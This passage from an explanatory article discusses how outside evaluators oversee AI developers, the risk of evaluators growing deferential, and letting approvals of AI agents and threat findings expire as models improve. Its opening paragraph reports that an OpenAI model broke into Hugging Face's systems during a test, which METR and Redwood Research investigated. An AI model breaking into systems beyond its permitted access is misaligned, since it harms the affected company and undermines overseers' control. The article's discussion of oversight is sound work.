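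In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. They could ask staff how the data had been compiled, and they requested a fuller set of records when the first was inadequate. But they could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

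These trials are good evidence that embedded evaluators can find faults that others miss, but both were short and had no comparison group, so they do not show that the arrangement prevents accidents. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They acknowledge that evaluators would learn trade secrets, that both sides would spend a lot of staff time, and that the few qualified organisations might have to cut back on other tests.

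Evaluators who stay for years may also start to think like their hosts. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia Business School examined why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had not acted sooner on risks at the banks it supervised. He found that its examiners, some of whom worked inside those banks, had often become too deferential. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before joining a competitor, but those measures mainly protect the developer's secrets. Rotating evaluators between developers would do more to keep them independent, though it would sacrifice some of the inside knowledge that made METR's first visit useful.

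### Expiry dates

An approval with no end date encourages people to defer to a result long after it has stopped applying. The bank can adopt the rule that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits and have its approval of the payments agent expire when the agent's version, instructions or access rights change. No study has yet compared organisations whose approvals expire with those whose approvals don't.

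For a threat, the finding's expiry date can be based on how fast models improve. Suppose an assessor finds that the best models can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human two hours, and the bank's security team thinks its defences would hold until models can complete eight-hour tasks. At AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, models would take about nine and a half months to double twice and reach eight hours. The estimate is uncertain and progress has sometimes come in jumps, so the managers might let the finding expire after four months. If nobody has produced a new one by then, they should plan as if models had reached eight hours.
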